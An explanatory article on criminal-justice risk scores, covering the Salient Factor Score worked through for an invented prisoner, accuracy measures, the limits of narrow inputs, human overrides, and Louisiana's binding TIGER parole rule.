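# Human oversight of risk scores in parole and sentencing when the score's inputs are too narrow

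## How risk scores enter bail, sentencing and parole decisions

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. A fixed rule computes it from recorded facts about that person. Judges, parole boards and prison services use risk scores when they decide whether to hold someone before trial, what sentence to impose and when to release a prisoner. Most of the research on them comes from the United States. The rule uses only a short list of facts, called its feature set, and nothing outside that list can affect the score. One common argument for leaving the decision with a human official is that a judge or a parole board can consider what the list leaves out. The strength of that argument depends first on what each official is deciding, how the score is calculated and how often it is right, and then on what officials do with their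 extra information.

### The three decisions

Bail is the first of these decisions. After an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides whether to release the defendant until trial on a signed promise to return, release him on a cash bond, or detain him. The question is whether he will come back to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime. Punishment is in principle no part of it, because no court has yet convicted him. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice to judges, reports that judges say they look at the pending charges, the criminal record, employment and local ties.

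At sentencing, judges consider more than risk. *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005), a study for the US Sentencing Commission, lists the four purposes of a sentence under federal law: just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public from further crimes by the offender, and education, treatment or training. A risk score bears mainly on protection of the public and does not measure how much punishment a robbery deserves. A judge who gives a low-risk defendant a long prison sentence may therefore agree with the score and impose the sentence as punishment.

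Parole is supervised release before a sentence ends, and a board usually decides whether to grant it. American boards have this power because of indeterminate sentencing, under which the court leaves the release date open. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, traces this system to an early twentieth-century belief that officials should diagnose each offender and fit the treatment to the diagnosis.

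The US Parole Commission makes parole decisions for federal prisoners. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Parole, Release, Supervision and Recommitment of Prisoners, Youth Offenders, and Juvenile Delinquents* (1977), as amended to July 2026, allows release only if the Commission finds that the prisoner has substantially observed the rules of the prison, that release would not make light of the offence or promote disrespect for the law, and that there is a reasonable probability that the prisoner will live at liberty without breaking the law or the conditions of parole. The Commission must consider, where available and relevant, reports from prison staff, the criminal record, medical and psychiatric examinations, the views of the sentencing judge and the prosecutor, a statement from the victim, and any relevant material the prisoner sends in. It therefore has much more information about the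 prisoner than any risk score uses.

For prisoners from the District of Columbia, the same Commission presumes that the minimum term has already met the need for punishment (Code of Federal Regulations, *Parole suitability criteria*, 2000). This narrows the question to risk, which it assesses with a score and a table of points.

### How past cases become points

The first such score came from Ernest Burgess, a Chicago sociologist, who in 1928 published a study of 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts from their files and, for each man, counted how many were favourable. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* calls this the first actuarial tool, meaning that it worked like an insurer's table, and lists marital status, criminal and employment history and misconduct in prison among its inputs. Burgess then looked up how many men at each count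 had violated parole. Here is his table for 1,000 of the men, with its nine bands merged into four:

| Favourable facts | Men | Parole violators | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 21 | 208 | 4 | 2% |
| 10 to 13 | 395 | 79 | 20% |
| 7 to 9 | 287 | 126 | 44% |
| 2 to 6 | 110 | 76 | 69% |

Later designers have mostly followed the same steps. They take people whose record after release is already known, look for facts in the file that separate those who reoffended from those who did not, give each fact some points, add up the points and cut the total into bands. If x₁ to xₖ are the facts, coded as numbers, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights, then

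score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

Burgess set every weight to 1. A designer who wants the data to set the weights will often use logistic regression. Where p is the probability of reoffending, this method finds the numbers b₀ to bₖ that best fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

across the past cases. The designer can then round the results to whole points, so that a clerk can do the sum by hand.

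A risk score's inputs are narrow partly by design, and designers do not choose them on statistical grounds alone. The researchers who built the first federal parole score left out some facts that predicted reoffending. They excluded arrests without a conviction because using them seemed unethical, a history of escape because too few prisoners had one, and other facts because they largely repeated those already on the list.

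### The Salient Factor Score

That federal score is the Salient Factor Score. The Commission's predecessor, the US Board of Parole, tried it out in 1972 and adopted it as its main decision-making instrument in October 1973. Maxfield and colleagues describe this as an effort to structure discretion and make decisions more equal. The score began with nine items, one of which was prior convictions. Prisoners with no prior convictions received 2 points, those with one or two received 1 point, and those with three or more received none. In the sample of 902 prisoners used to develop the first version, 88.5 percent of the first group succeeded after release, compared with 72.5 percent of the second and 60.1 percent of the third.

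The U.S. Parole Commission has changed the items in its risk score, the Salient Factor Score. *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners*, a 1995 Commission rule, added a point for people who were 41 or older when they committed the offence. In 1998 the Commission gave more weight to age and to earlier terms of confinement, and deleted an item on drug abuse. The remaining items cover criminal history and demographics and need no interview, according to *Salient Factor Score 98*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's official profile of the tool. Almost all are static factors, meaning a person cannot change them by effort.

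The 1998 version, still in the rules, has six items, and a higher total means a lower risk. A "commitment" here is a sentence of confinement of more than 30 days.

| Item | Fact | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prior convictions, adult or juvenile | None 3; one 2; two or three 1; four or more 0 |
| B | Prior commitments | None 2; one or two 1; three or more 0 |
| C | Age when the current offence began, combined with prior commitments | Age 26 or over: 3 with up to three commitments, 2 with four, 1 with five or more. Age 22 to 25: 2, 1 or 0 on the same steps. Age 20 or 21: 1 with up to three, otherwise 0. Age 19 or under: 0 |
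| D | No prior commitment, or at least three years in the community since the last one | Yes 1; no 0 |
| E | Not on probation or parole, in confinement or on the run at the time of the offence | Yes 1; no 0 |
| F | Aged 41 or over when the offence began, and items A to E total 9 or less | Yes 1; no 0 |

(The published rules print "−2" for a clean record under item B. The worksheet that Maxfield and colleagues reproduce has 2, the only value that lets a total reach the maximum of 10.)

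Martin Hale, an invented prisoner, committed a burglary at 17, and a juvenile court sent him to a secure institution for six months. At 19 he got two years of probation for theft. At 20 he committed another burglary and went to state prison, and he was paroled at 22. Ten months later, aged 23, he robbed a bank and tied up a teller, and a federal judge sentenced him to fifteen years.

Hale gets 1 point on item A for three prior convictions and 1 point on item B because two of them led to commitments. He gets 2 points on item C because he was 23 and had fewer than four commitments. He gets no points on item D because he had been out for less than three years, and none on item E because he was on parole. He also gets no points for being older, since he was well under 41. His total score is 4.

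The Commission's guidelines sort totals into four bands: very good (8 to 10), good (6 or 7), fair (4 or 5) and poor (0 to 3). Hale is a "fair" risk. A second scale grades the offence from one to eight, and robbery with a victim tied up falls in Category Six. The table gives a customary range of 64 to 78 months in custody before release for a "fair" risk with a Category Six offence. A "good" score would have meant 52 to 64 months, and a "poor" one 78 to 100.

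Small differences in the record can matter a lot near the edge of a band. Suppose Hale had a fourth conviction, for trespassing. Under the scoring manual in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013), a minor trespassing conviction counts if the sentence was at least a year of probation or more than 30 days of confinement. Hale's score stays at 4 if he was sentenced to eleven months of probation, but twelve months would lower it to 3 and raise the top of his range from 78 months to 100.

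Hale's conduct in prison affects his release date separately from his score. The months in the table apply to prisoners with good conduct and progress in prison programmes, and the Commission can delay release for misconduct. It normally holds the first hearing within 120 days of a prisoner's arrival, and can set a provisional release date years ahead at that hearing. Later hearings, held every two years in a case like Hale's, can bring the date forward only for superior achievement in programmes or other clearly exceptional circumstances. His score does not rise above 4 at any of these hearings. For District of Columbia prisoners, by contrast, the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) assign numbers to factors from both before and after imprisonment began, though the Salient Factor Score itself does not change.

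Congress has since abolished parole for new federal crimes, so the Commission now handles older sentences and District of Columbia cases. The score is still a useful example because all its rules are public.

### Other tools in use

The federal government and California adopted risk-scoring instruments in the 1970s, and 26 more states had done so by 2004. The Council of State Governments Justice Center (2013) places the Salient Factor Score in a second generation of tools, which relied mainly on historical facts instead of unstructured professional judgment.

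The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) dates from the 1990s and grew out of clinical psychology and criminology. It covers work, companions and drug use as well as the criminal record, and sentencing courts and probation services in many countries use it. COMPAS is made by Equivant, a private company formerly called Northpointe, which has published little about how the tool works. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a bail tool that uses nine factors drawn from the defendant's age, the charges and the record of convictions, jail terms and missed court dates.

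Most of these tools are sums of the kind shown above, though news coverage often presents them as artificial intelligence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest something close to a linear formula, and that the PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression with the results rounded to whole numbers. The only advanced machine-learning system they found in use was the Pennsylvania parole board's, which averages the output of many decision trees. It is also unclear whether more complex methods predict crime better. Machine learning tends to help most with rich data such as images, sound or text, while a criminal justice file provides only a few numbers for age, past convictions, pending charges and perhaps employment.

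Federal sentencing has its own score, the Criminal History Category, which the Sentencing Commission modelled largely on the Salient Factor Score. It is meant both to predict reoffending and to reflect how blameworthy a repeat offender is. The Commission left out age for policy reasons.

### How well the scores predict

Sorting people by a score requires a threshold for who counts as risky enough. Among Burgess's 1,000 men, a board that refused parole to everyone with six or fewer favourable facts would have held 110, of whom 76 violated parole and 34 did not (false positives). It would also have released 209 men who violated (false negatives). Moving the threshold to nine or fewer facts on the same score would have cut the false negatives to 83 but raised the false positives to 195. Choosing between these thresholds means deciding how many men to hold needlessly to prevent one violation.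 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say of thresholds in general that this choice is normative, not empirical.

The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of a tool's quality. If fewer than 5 percent of a group reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For Burgess's full nine bands, with ties counted as half, the AUC is about 0.79. That figure overstates the accuracy of his table because it is calculated on the same men whose records he used to build it.

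Risk scores usually predict less accurately on new cases. Maxfield and colleagues applied the Salient Factor Score to a sample of 6,062 US citizens sentenced in federal courts in fiscal year 1992, excluding those who had not yet spent two years in the community. The score's AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the Criminal History Category, but the gap disappeared when they added age to the Criminal History Category. They also found that a point represented a different change in risk depending on the item. With the other items held equal, one more point on item A was associated with a 35 percent lower rate of reoffending, and one more point on item E with only a 12 percent lower rate, though each adds one point to the total. Item B made no detectable difference once the other items were included.

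Other tools perform similarly. For six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 in a 2021 review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. For nine sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues (2022) found AUCs from 0.42 to 0.82, or from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. At an AUC of 0.70, a tool gives the wrong person the higher score in about three pairs out of ten, so its scores are useful for assessing a large group but rather weak evidence about an individual.

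The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Halving every percentage a tool produces would leave its AUC unchanged, even though the percentages would then be badly wrong. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, would reveal the error. If a tool is well calibrated, about 40 in 100 people scored at 40 percent will reoffend. Very few validation studies report calibration. The Commission's guidelines do not attach a percentage to the word "fair", so an examiner who thinks Hale is a lower risk than his score indicates has no stated probability to disagree with.

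All these figures also depend on what counts as reoffending. Studies usually count rearrests or new convictions, which miss the many crimes that never reach the police. The number that do can vary with local police resources. Maxfield and colleagues counted reconvictions, rearrests with no recorded outcome and revocations of supervision, and warned that FBI records miss some offences and many case outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes such as missed court dates and breaches of parole conditions, which they think depend less on policing. That seems right for court dates but is less obvious for parole breaches, which a supervising officer has to notice and report.

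### Advisory and binding scores

A decision-maker may weigh or disregard an advisory score. The Salient Factor Score is advisory, since under the Commission's rules "clinical evaluation of risk may override this predictive aid" where circumstances warrant. Connecticut's parole board has its own version, created in the 1990s to give members additional information, according to a Central Connecticut State University study of its validity. Most American paroling authorities have adopted guidelines, policy-driven instruments or risk tools of some kind, according to *The Future of Parole in America* (2017).

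A binding score determines the decision or prevents a hearing, and officials cannot depart from it. Louisiana has made its TIGER score binding for parole.

The federal manual includes suggested reasons for an override, which is an official's decision to depart from the score's recommendation. Serious or repeated military misconduct may count against a prisoner, even though the score excludes purely military offences. So may persuasive evidence that he committed a crime for which his conviction was invalid, or very old assaults that the scoring rules exclude. A long crime-free period may put him in a better band than his points do, even if it is shorter than the ten years needed for an old record to stop counting. The Commission must give the prisoner his points for each item and its specific reasons for any decision outside the range, and he can appeal on the ground that his points were added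 up wrongly.

An examiner can depart from the table in Hale's case in two ways. She can conclude that he is a better or worse risk than "fair". Or she can accept "fair" and still go outside the 64 to 78 months, for example because the robbery was unusually cruel or because Hale played a minor part in it. Both are recorded as departures, but in the second case she does not dispute the score.

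## What a narrow feature set leaves out

An examiner who thinks Martin Hale is a better risk than "fair" needs a reason from outside the six items, because Hale's score of 4 already accounts for everything they cover. The designers' choice of items determines how many such reasons exist.

Designers often have far more facts to choose from than they use. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), the designers of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison service's risk tool, started with more than 100 facts in 2009. They tested which ones were associated with reoffending and other outcomes, and consulted experts before settling on a list. A short list has practical advantages. Central Connecticut State University counts it as a benefit of the Salient Factor Score that the items are few, objective, easy to score and impossible for offenders to manipulate.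 But a fact that a prisoner cannot manipulate is usually also one that he cannot improve by honest effort.

### Static and dynamic factors

Age at first arrest and past convictions are static factors, meaning no effort can change them. Dynamic factors, such as drug use, employment and behaviour in prison, can change through a person's conduct or circumstances.

Current age can be classed as static or dynamic. The Congressional Research Service (2015), which advises the US Congress, counts it as dynamic because it changes on its own. It is static if a dynamic factor must be one that a person can change through effort. Under either definition, a tool that uses current age can give a man a different score at 50 from the one he had at 25. The Salient Factor Score uses age at the time of the offence, so Hale is scored as a 23-year-old for his whole sentence. In 1995 a member of the public suggested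 using age at release, which the U.S. Parole Commission's own research had focused on. The Commission replied that this was "not practical", because the release date results from applying the guidelines. Using age at the parole hearing would have avoided this circularity, but the Commission did not discuss that option in its published reply.

A criminal record can also change, but only by getting longer. Public Safety Canada's *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (2007) points out that when a person is assessed on past behaviour, his risk level can only stay the same or go up. This applies even to items that seem to describe a current problem. For example, someone who gets a point for a history of drug abuse keeps it after learning to abstain.

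The Canadian paper acknowledges that a minority of items in these older tools can lower a person's risk level. The Salient Factor Score gives a point for three years in the community since the last commitment and ignores some convictions after ten clean years. Both periods end when the current offence begins, so they help a man who reoffends after a long gap but cannot lower Hale's risk level while he serves his present sentence.

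Static-99, a common tool for people convicted of sexual offences, has the same limitation. Staff can complete it from the file without meeting the person. *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), a German work on risk tools, quotes the forensic psychiatrist Volker Dittmann, who wrote that such tools make the offender a prisoner of his biography.

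Later designers added dynamic factors partly for reasons other than accuracy. According to *Interventions over Predictions* (2017), many of these factors predicted reoffending less well than age and criminal history but gave staff more options for treatment.

### Four kinds of omission

Suppose Hale was addicted to heroin when he robbed the bank. Four years into his sentence, he has completed treatment and stayed off drugs. He also has a lung disease so severe that he needs oxygen to cross a room, but his Salient Factor Score is still 4.

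Some facts are missing from a score because they happened after someone computed it. This can affect any tool, even one that uses only dynamic factors. If staff recorded Hale as an active drug user when he arrived and he later stopped, the entry would stay wrong until someone reassessed him. The remedy is to reassess people regularly, and Public Safety Canada reports that doing so improves prediction with tools that include dynamic factors.

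Reassessment does not help when the inputs don't cover what has changed. An examiner who fills in Hale's worksheet again will find the same three convictions, two commitments and age at the offence, and get 4 again. The worksheet has had no drug item since 1998, so his treatment does not affect the total. Even a pardon may make no difference, because a pardoned conviction still counts under the manual in the Code of Federal Regulations unless the pardon was on grounds of innocence.

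Other facts are missing because they are too rare for anyone to have coded them. A designer needs past cases to work out how many points to give a fact. If three of the 902 prisoners in the sample for the first Salient Factor Score had been as ill as Hale and none of them had reoffended, that would prove very little. Three people who each had a 50 percent risk would all avoid reoffending one time in eight. Broader tools do not necessarily fill the gap. Public Safety Canada lists physical health among the minor needs that are not major predictors of crime, which may be right for most ailments but is doubtful for a man who cannot walk across a room. A rare fact that plainly changes the prediction for one person, as Hale's illness may, is known as a broken-leg fact.

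A score can also understate a prisoner's risk when it leaves out relevant facts. When the U.S. Parole Commission began to give older offenders an extra point in their favour, it warned that some members of organised crime could be expected to continue offending despite their age, and it allowed examiners to depart upwards in such cases.

Finally, some reasons for granting or denying parole are not predictions. An examiner may think that Hale has not yet served the punishment he deserves for tying up a teller, or that the state should let a very sick man go home even if his risk has not changed. The U.S. Parole Commission put the District of Columbia's Medical and Geriatric Parole Act into its regulations when it took over the District's parole cases. Adding inputs to a risk score would not cover desert or mercy, because the result would still be an estimate of risk. Hale's illness can therefore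 matter both as evidence that he is less likely to reoffend and as a reason for compassion.

### Recorded facts, private information and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set out a simple framework for comparing a tool with a judge. Let the outcome Y be 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not, and let X be the recorded facts the tool uses. The tool's prediction is f(X), where f is its fixed rule. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is private information (facts available to the judge but not to the tool) and ε is noise (cues that affect the judge but carry little or no information about the outcome).

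Their examples of U are expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo, and their examples of noise include demeanour and fatigue. The two are hard to separate in practice. A judge learns of a defendant's remorse largely from his demeanour, so she may believe she is using private information when she is responding to noise. Judges may also combine the same facts less consistently than a formula does. More information can therefore help a judge predict better, but does not guarantee that she will.

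The framework also shows exactly what a score leaves out. A well-built score estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of reoffending given the recorded facts. This is an average:

P(Y = 1 | X) = the average of P(Y = 1 | X, U) over everyone with the same X.

People who share the same X but differ in U all get the same score, however different their risks are. Take 100 people scored at 40 percent, of whom 20 share a fact that nobody recorded:

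| Group | People | Risk | Expected to reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the unrecorded fact | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Without it | 80 | 47.5% | 38 |
| Everyone | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Suppose a score gives 100 people a 40 percent risk of reoffending, and 40 of them would reoffend if released. The score is perfectly calibrated for this group. But a board that releases only people whose risk is below 30 percent will hold all 100, including 20 whose actual risk is well below that limit. Eighteen of those 20 would not have reoffended.

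Designers of risk tools generally choose to leave out gender, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that treating women like men can overpredict women's reoffending. A judge who adjusts for gender may predict better, but she also brings back a fact that the designers chose to exclude. The loss of accuracy alone does not settle whether an official should correct the omission.

### How much a missing fact costs

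One way to measure the error in a set of forecasts is to subtract each forecast from the outcome, square the difference and take the average. If all 100 people get a forecast of 0.40, the 40 who reoffend each contribute 0.6², or 0.36, and the 60 who do not each contribute 0.4², or 0.16. The expected squared error is

0.40 × 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.16 = 0.24.

Now give the 20 people a forecast of 0.10 and the other 80 a forecast of 0.475. When a forecast equals the true risk p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), so the average becomes

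0.20 × (0.10 × 0.90) + 0.80 × (0.475 × 0.525) = 0.2175.

Knowing the fact reduces the error by 0.0225, less than a tenth of the original, because most of the uncertainty remains. Yet it changes the right decision for one person in five. The U.S. Parole Commission reported a similar result after the federal Bureau of Prisons tested the extra point for older offenders on 1,205 people released in 1987. The score's Mean Cost Rating, a measure of predictive accuracy, rose only from 0.54 to 0.56, but about 5 percent of the sample moved into a better risk category.

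More training cases with the same inputs cannot produce this gain. Every rule that uses only X must give all 100 people the same number, and the best single number is 0.40. A designer's estimate of that number will typically be off by about five percentage points with 100 past cases and about half a point with 10,000, but the expected squared error still cannot fall below 0.24. A more complicated formula using only X has the same limit because it cannot distinguish the 20 from the 80 either.

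Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Distinguishing the Indistinguishable*, prove a general result about this situation. They start with a set of cases that are indistinguishable to a class of models, which means that within the set no model's predictions have more than a tiny covariance, α, with the outcome. They then take an expert's forecast Ŷ for each case and fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from it. The squared error of this combined prediction is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

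4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

In the example, α is zero because all 100 people have identical inputs. Suppose an official marks each of the 20 as 0 and everyone else as 1. The covariance between her marks and the outcomes is 0.38 − 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.06, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 4 × 0.06² = 0.0144. The actual gain is the 0.0225 found above. If her marks were unrelated to the outcomes, the covariance would be zero and the fitted line would not depend on them.

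Alur and colleagues apply the method to chest X-rays. If a doctor can tell which of two patients with identical X-rays has a collapsed lung, the doctor must have information that the X-rays do not contain. Doctors did not beat the algorithms on average, but the method identified nearly 30 percent of patients for whom the doctors' judgment could significantly improve the algorithms' predictions. This supports recording human judgments and using them where they have proved informative. It does not show that predictions improve when officials decide for themselves when to overrule a score, because the method gives weight to a judgment only where past outcomes justify it.

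Noise can easily cancel the benefit. Suppose the official correctly picks out 16 of the 20 low-risk people but also picks 20 of the other 80 by mistake. About 11 of the 36 people she recommends for release will reoffend, a rate of 31 percent, which is above the board's limit of 30 percent.

A missing fact also has to be informative. Suppose that, among people with Hale's score, 40 percent reoffend and 90 percent complete drug treatment. If 70 percent of those who don't complete treatment reoffend, then about 37 percent of those who do complete it reoffend. Hale's treatment would therefore lower his forecast by only three points, because most people with his score completed treatment too. His lung disease is much rarer, so the average barely reflects it. Even so, an illness that makes another bank robbery very unlikely may not prevent fraud by telephone.

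### Other faults in a score

People often confuse complaints about missing information with complaints about biased data. Suppose two men steal equally often, but one lives on a street with twice as many police patrols. He is convicted more often, so his score is worse, and he is also more likely to be rearrested after release. A calibration check that compares scores with rearrests will not reveal this bias. Human decision-makers do not automatically avoid it either. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* that bail decisions and judges' sentencing guidelines also use criminal history and arrest records.

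Earlier court decisions may affect a person's actual risk as well as their record. In an undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice*, Laufer (2019) found evidence in Philadelphia court dockets that imprisonment makes later convictions more likely, even after controlling for known risk factors. If that is right, a score that counts earlier prison terms may predict accurately while penalising people for harm that prison did to them. But the same pattern would appear if judges had imprisoned people who seemed more dangerous for reasons the dockets do not record.

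A score can also go wrong because the population has changed since designers built it, or because an agency uses it in a different place. People given a 40 percent risk of reoffending might now reoffend at a rate of 30 percent. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, say that developers usually build decision tools for a different population, task or setting from the one where agencies use them. Wang and colleagues compared data from Broward County in Florida with data from Kentucky and found that models built in one place tended to predict less well in the other. They recommend building models on local data and updating them periodically. This can work without new inputs, because the problem is that the score relies on a relationship between the recorded facts and reoffending that is outdated or comes from another place.

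Designers can also give a recorded fact the wrong weight. Palo Alto University summarises a study of 7,350 federal offenders assessed with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which found that within each risk category, people aged 41 or over had lower arrest rates than people aged 25 or under. This looks like the example of the 20 and the 80, but the tool already used age, so designers could reduce the error by changing the weight it gives to age.

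These differences matter when an agency looks for a remedy:

| Fault | Would a calibration check on recent local cases reveal it? | Would refitting the same inputs to those cases repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | No, unless someone records the fact for the check | No |
| Uneven policing | No, if the outcome is rearrest | No |
| A changed population | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong weight on a recorded fact | Often only if the check compares groups | Usually |

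An official's knowledge of a person gives her an advantage over a risk score only when the score omits a fact she knows. She may also notice that the score is out of date, but agencies can correct that for everyone by refitting it.

### Which 40 of the 100?

Critics sometimes object that a score of 40 percent cannot show which 40 people in a group of 100 will reoffend, and conclude that it provides no information about any one of them. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (2020) discusses the dispute over whether group-based tools help assess an individual. It defines risk assessment as using risk factors to estimate the probability of an outcome in a population. The critics are right that such an estimate does not determine what Hale will do.

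But the same is true of human forecasts. Suppose an examiner interviews Hale, reads his medical file and puts his risk at 10 percent. If she is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people she rates at 10 percent will reoffend, and she cannot say which 10. She also relies on groups. She thinks treatment has made Hale safer because she believes treated people reoffend less often than untreated people.

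She could predict that Hale will or will not reoffend instead of giving a percentage, but this would hide her uncertainty without reducing it. If she predicted that none of the 100 people in the example would reoffend, she would be wrong about 40 of them. Her average squared error would be 0.40, compared with 0.24 if she forecast 40 percent for everyone.

Group rates are also useful for individual decisions. A board that releases the 20 people with a 10 percent risk can expect two of them to reoffend. If it instead releases 20 people from the group with a 47.5 percent risk, it can expect nine or ten. The board cannot know in advance who in either group will reoffend, but it has a good reason to prefer releasing the first.

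The complaint is sound if it means that the score puts Hale in too broad a group. Some people with his score of 4 have, like him, completed drug treatment and are seriously ill. If they reoffend much less often than people with that score overall, a board that looks only at the score is ignoring relevant information about him.

Smaller groups, however, contain fewer past cases, so their observed reoffending rates are less reliable. If the Commission had records of only 25 earlier prisoners who matched Hale in all these respects, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent when the true rate was 40 percent. An examiner will rarely have even 25 such cases to count, so she has to estimate the rate from her own experience.

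## Louisiana's parole law and the claim to be judged on what one can change

The federal rules treat Martin Hale's score as advice, so an examiner who thinks it is wrong may depart from it. Since August 2024, however, Louisiana law has allowed parole only for prisoners rated low risk, so the state's parole board cannot parole anyone with a higher rating, even if it thinks the rating is wrong. The tool that produces the rating relies mostly on facts about the prisoner's past. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and the New Orleans outlet Verite News published an investigation of the law in April 2025. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole.

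### How TIGER came to decide parole

Louisiana's parole board had risk scores long before they were binding. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections introduced its first tool, the Louisiana Risk/Needs Assessment, in 2005. A 2011 law required the department to assess every prisoner eligible for parole and give the board the result, according to *JRI CaseStudy Louisiana*.

The current tool is TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which the department has used since 2018. Edward Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University (LSU), and Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who also teaches there, developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), they used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons.

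TIGER was originally meant to direct services. Nordyke told ProPublica that prisons would give the people at highest risk extensive addiction counselling, therapy and job training. A 2017 award from the Bureau of Justice Assistance paid for services to 1,000 people at moderate to high risk. Louisiana now treats a moderate rating, once a reason to help a prisoner, as a reason to refuse parole.

Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) reports that nobody intended TIGER for individual parole decisions. But LSU's own publicity in 2021 described the score as a guide to who should or shouldn't get parole. Nordyke had already used a favourable score in 2016 to help win parole for Andrew Hundley, who had served 19 years for a murder he committed at 15. In these cases, though, the score was still advisory.

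ProPublica lists five kinds of input to the risk score: the crimes a prisoner committed, his work history, his age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier parole revocations. The score includes nothing he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. TIGER separately assesses needs, such as mental health and past substance abuse, to help parole officers plan supervision. LSU's account does not list the risk items or their weights, and the corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about the tool. A Louisiana prisoner has nothing comparable to the published worksheet that Hale can use to check his score of 4.

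LSU claims that TIGER is at least 80 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for the older tool. LSU also reports that about 42 percent of parolees returned to prison within five years, so a tool that predicted no returns at all would have been right about 58 percent of the time, almost as often as the older tool. If TIGER's 80 percent refers to the same outcome, it is a real improvement. But the figure does not measure how often people rated moderate return to prison, which is what matters when the law treats them all alike.

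### What the 2024 act changed

State Senator Patrick McMath sponsored the bill. It passed the House by 72 votes to 31, and Governor Jeff Landry signed it on 5 March 2024, according to Plural Policy's *SB 5* (2024). The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) sets out the conditions that a prisoner must now meet before a panel can grant parole:

- no major disciplinary offence in the 36 months before he becomes eligible;
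- 100 hours of pre-release programmes, if his prison offers them;
- substance abuse treatment, where it applies to him;
- a literacy, adult education or job-skills course, or a high school equivalency certificate;
- a low-risk rating from a validated tool that the corrections secretary has approved.

Every member of the panel must also vote for release.

The low-risk condition predates the act. The Louisiana Legislature's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) included it in one special route to parole. It was also part of the general rule that the act replaced, whose text appears in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024). Under that rule, two votes out of three could release a prisoner who met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. A prisoner with a moderate rating needed all three votes. The act made a low-risk rating a condition for any parole.

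The new list does include things a prisoner can change, such as his conduct and education, but he must meet every condition. A man with a moderate rating therefore has no chance of parole even if he keeps prison rules, and breaking them can disqualify a man with a low rating.

The act governs the granting of parole and does not expressly forbid a hearing, but the effect is the same in practice because a hearing that cannot end in release has little point. The act also does not name TIGER, so the corrections secretary could apparently approve another validated tool, including one that counted treatment and conduct in prison, without a new law.

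A separate act ended parole for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024, with some exceptions, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024). The low-risk rule therefore mostly affects people who committed their crimes before that date.

McMath defended his bill by telling a Senate committee that unrealistic petitions were taking up the board's time and delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica checked the board's annual reports and found that the number of cases it heard fell by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. This weakens McMath's argument but does not quite refute it, since a board can hear fewer cases while its queue grows. A backlog would justify hearing low-risk prisoners first, but that does not require barring everyone else. Under the act, the board must instead schedule hearings in the order in which prisoners apply, as far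 as feasible.

### Why paroles fell

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. ProPublica also found that the number of people paroled fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six after the law took effect.

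The cancelled hearings account for only part of that drop. Seventy hearings were cancelled in four and a half months, or about 16 a month. If the board had granted parole in half of them, roughly its earlier rate, it would have released about eight more people a month, but the actual drop was 26 a month. The score's effect could be larger than the cancellations suggest, because they don't include prisoners who never got a hearing date.

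Later figures from Verite News compare Landry's first two years in office with the two years before:

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroles per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

At the earlier success rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles instead of 185. The low-risk rule cannot easily explain this part of the fall, because it removed the prisoners with worse ratings and so should, if anything, have raised the success rate of those who remained.

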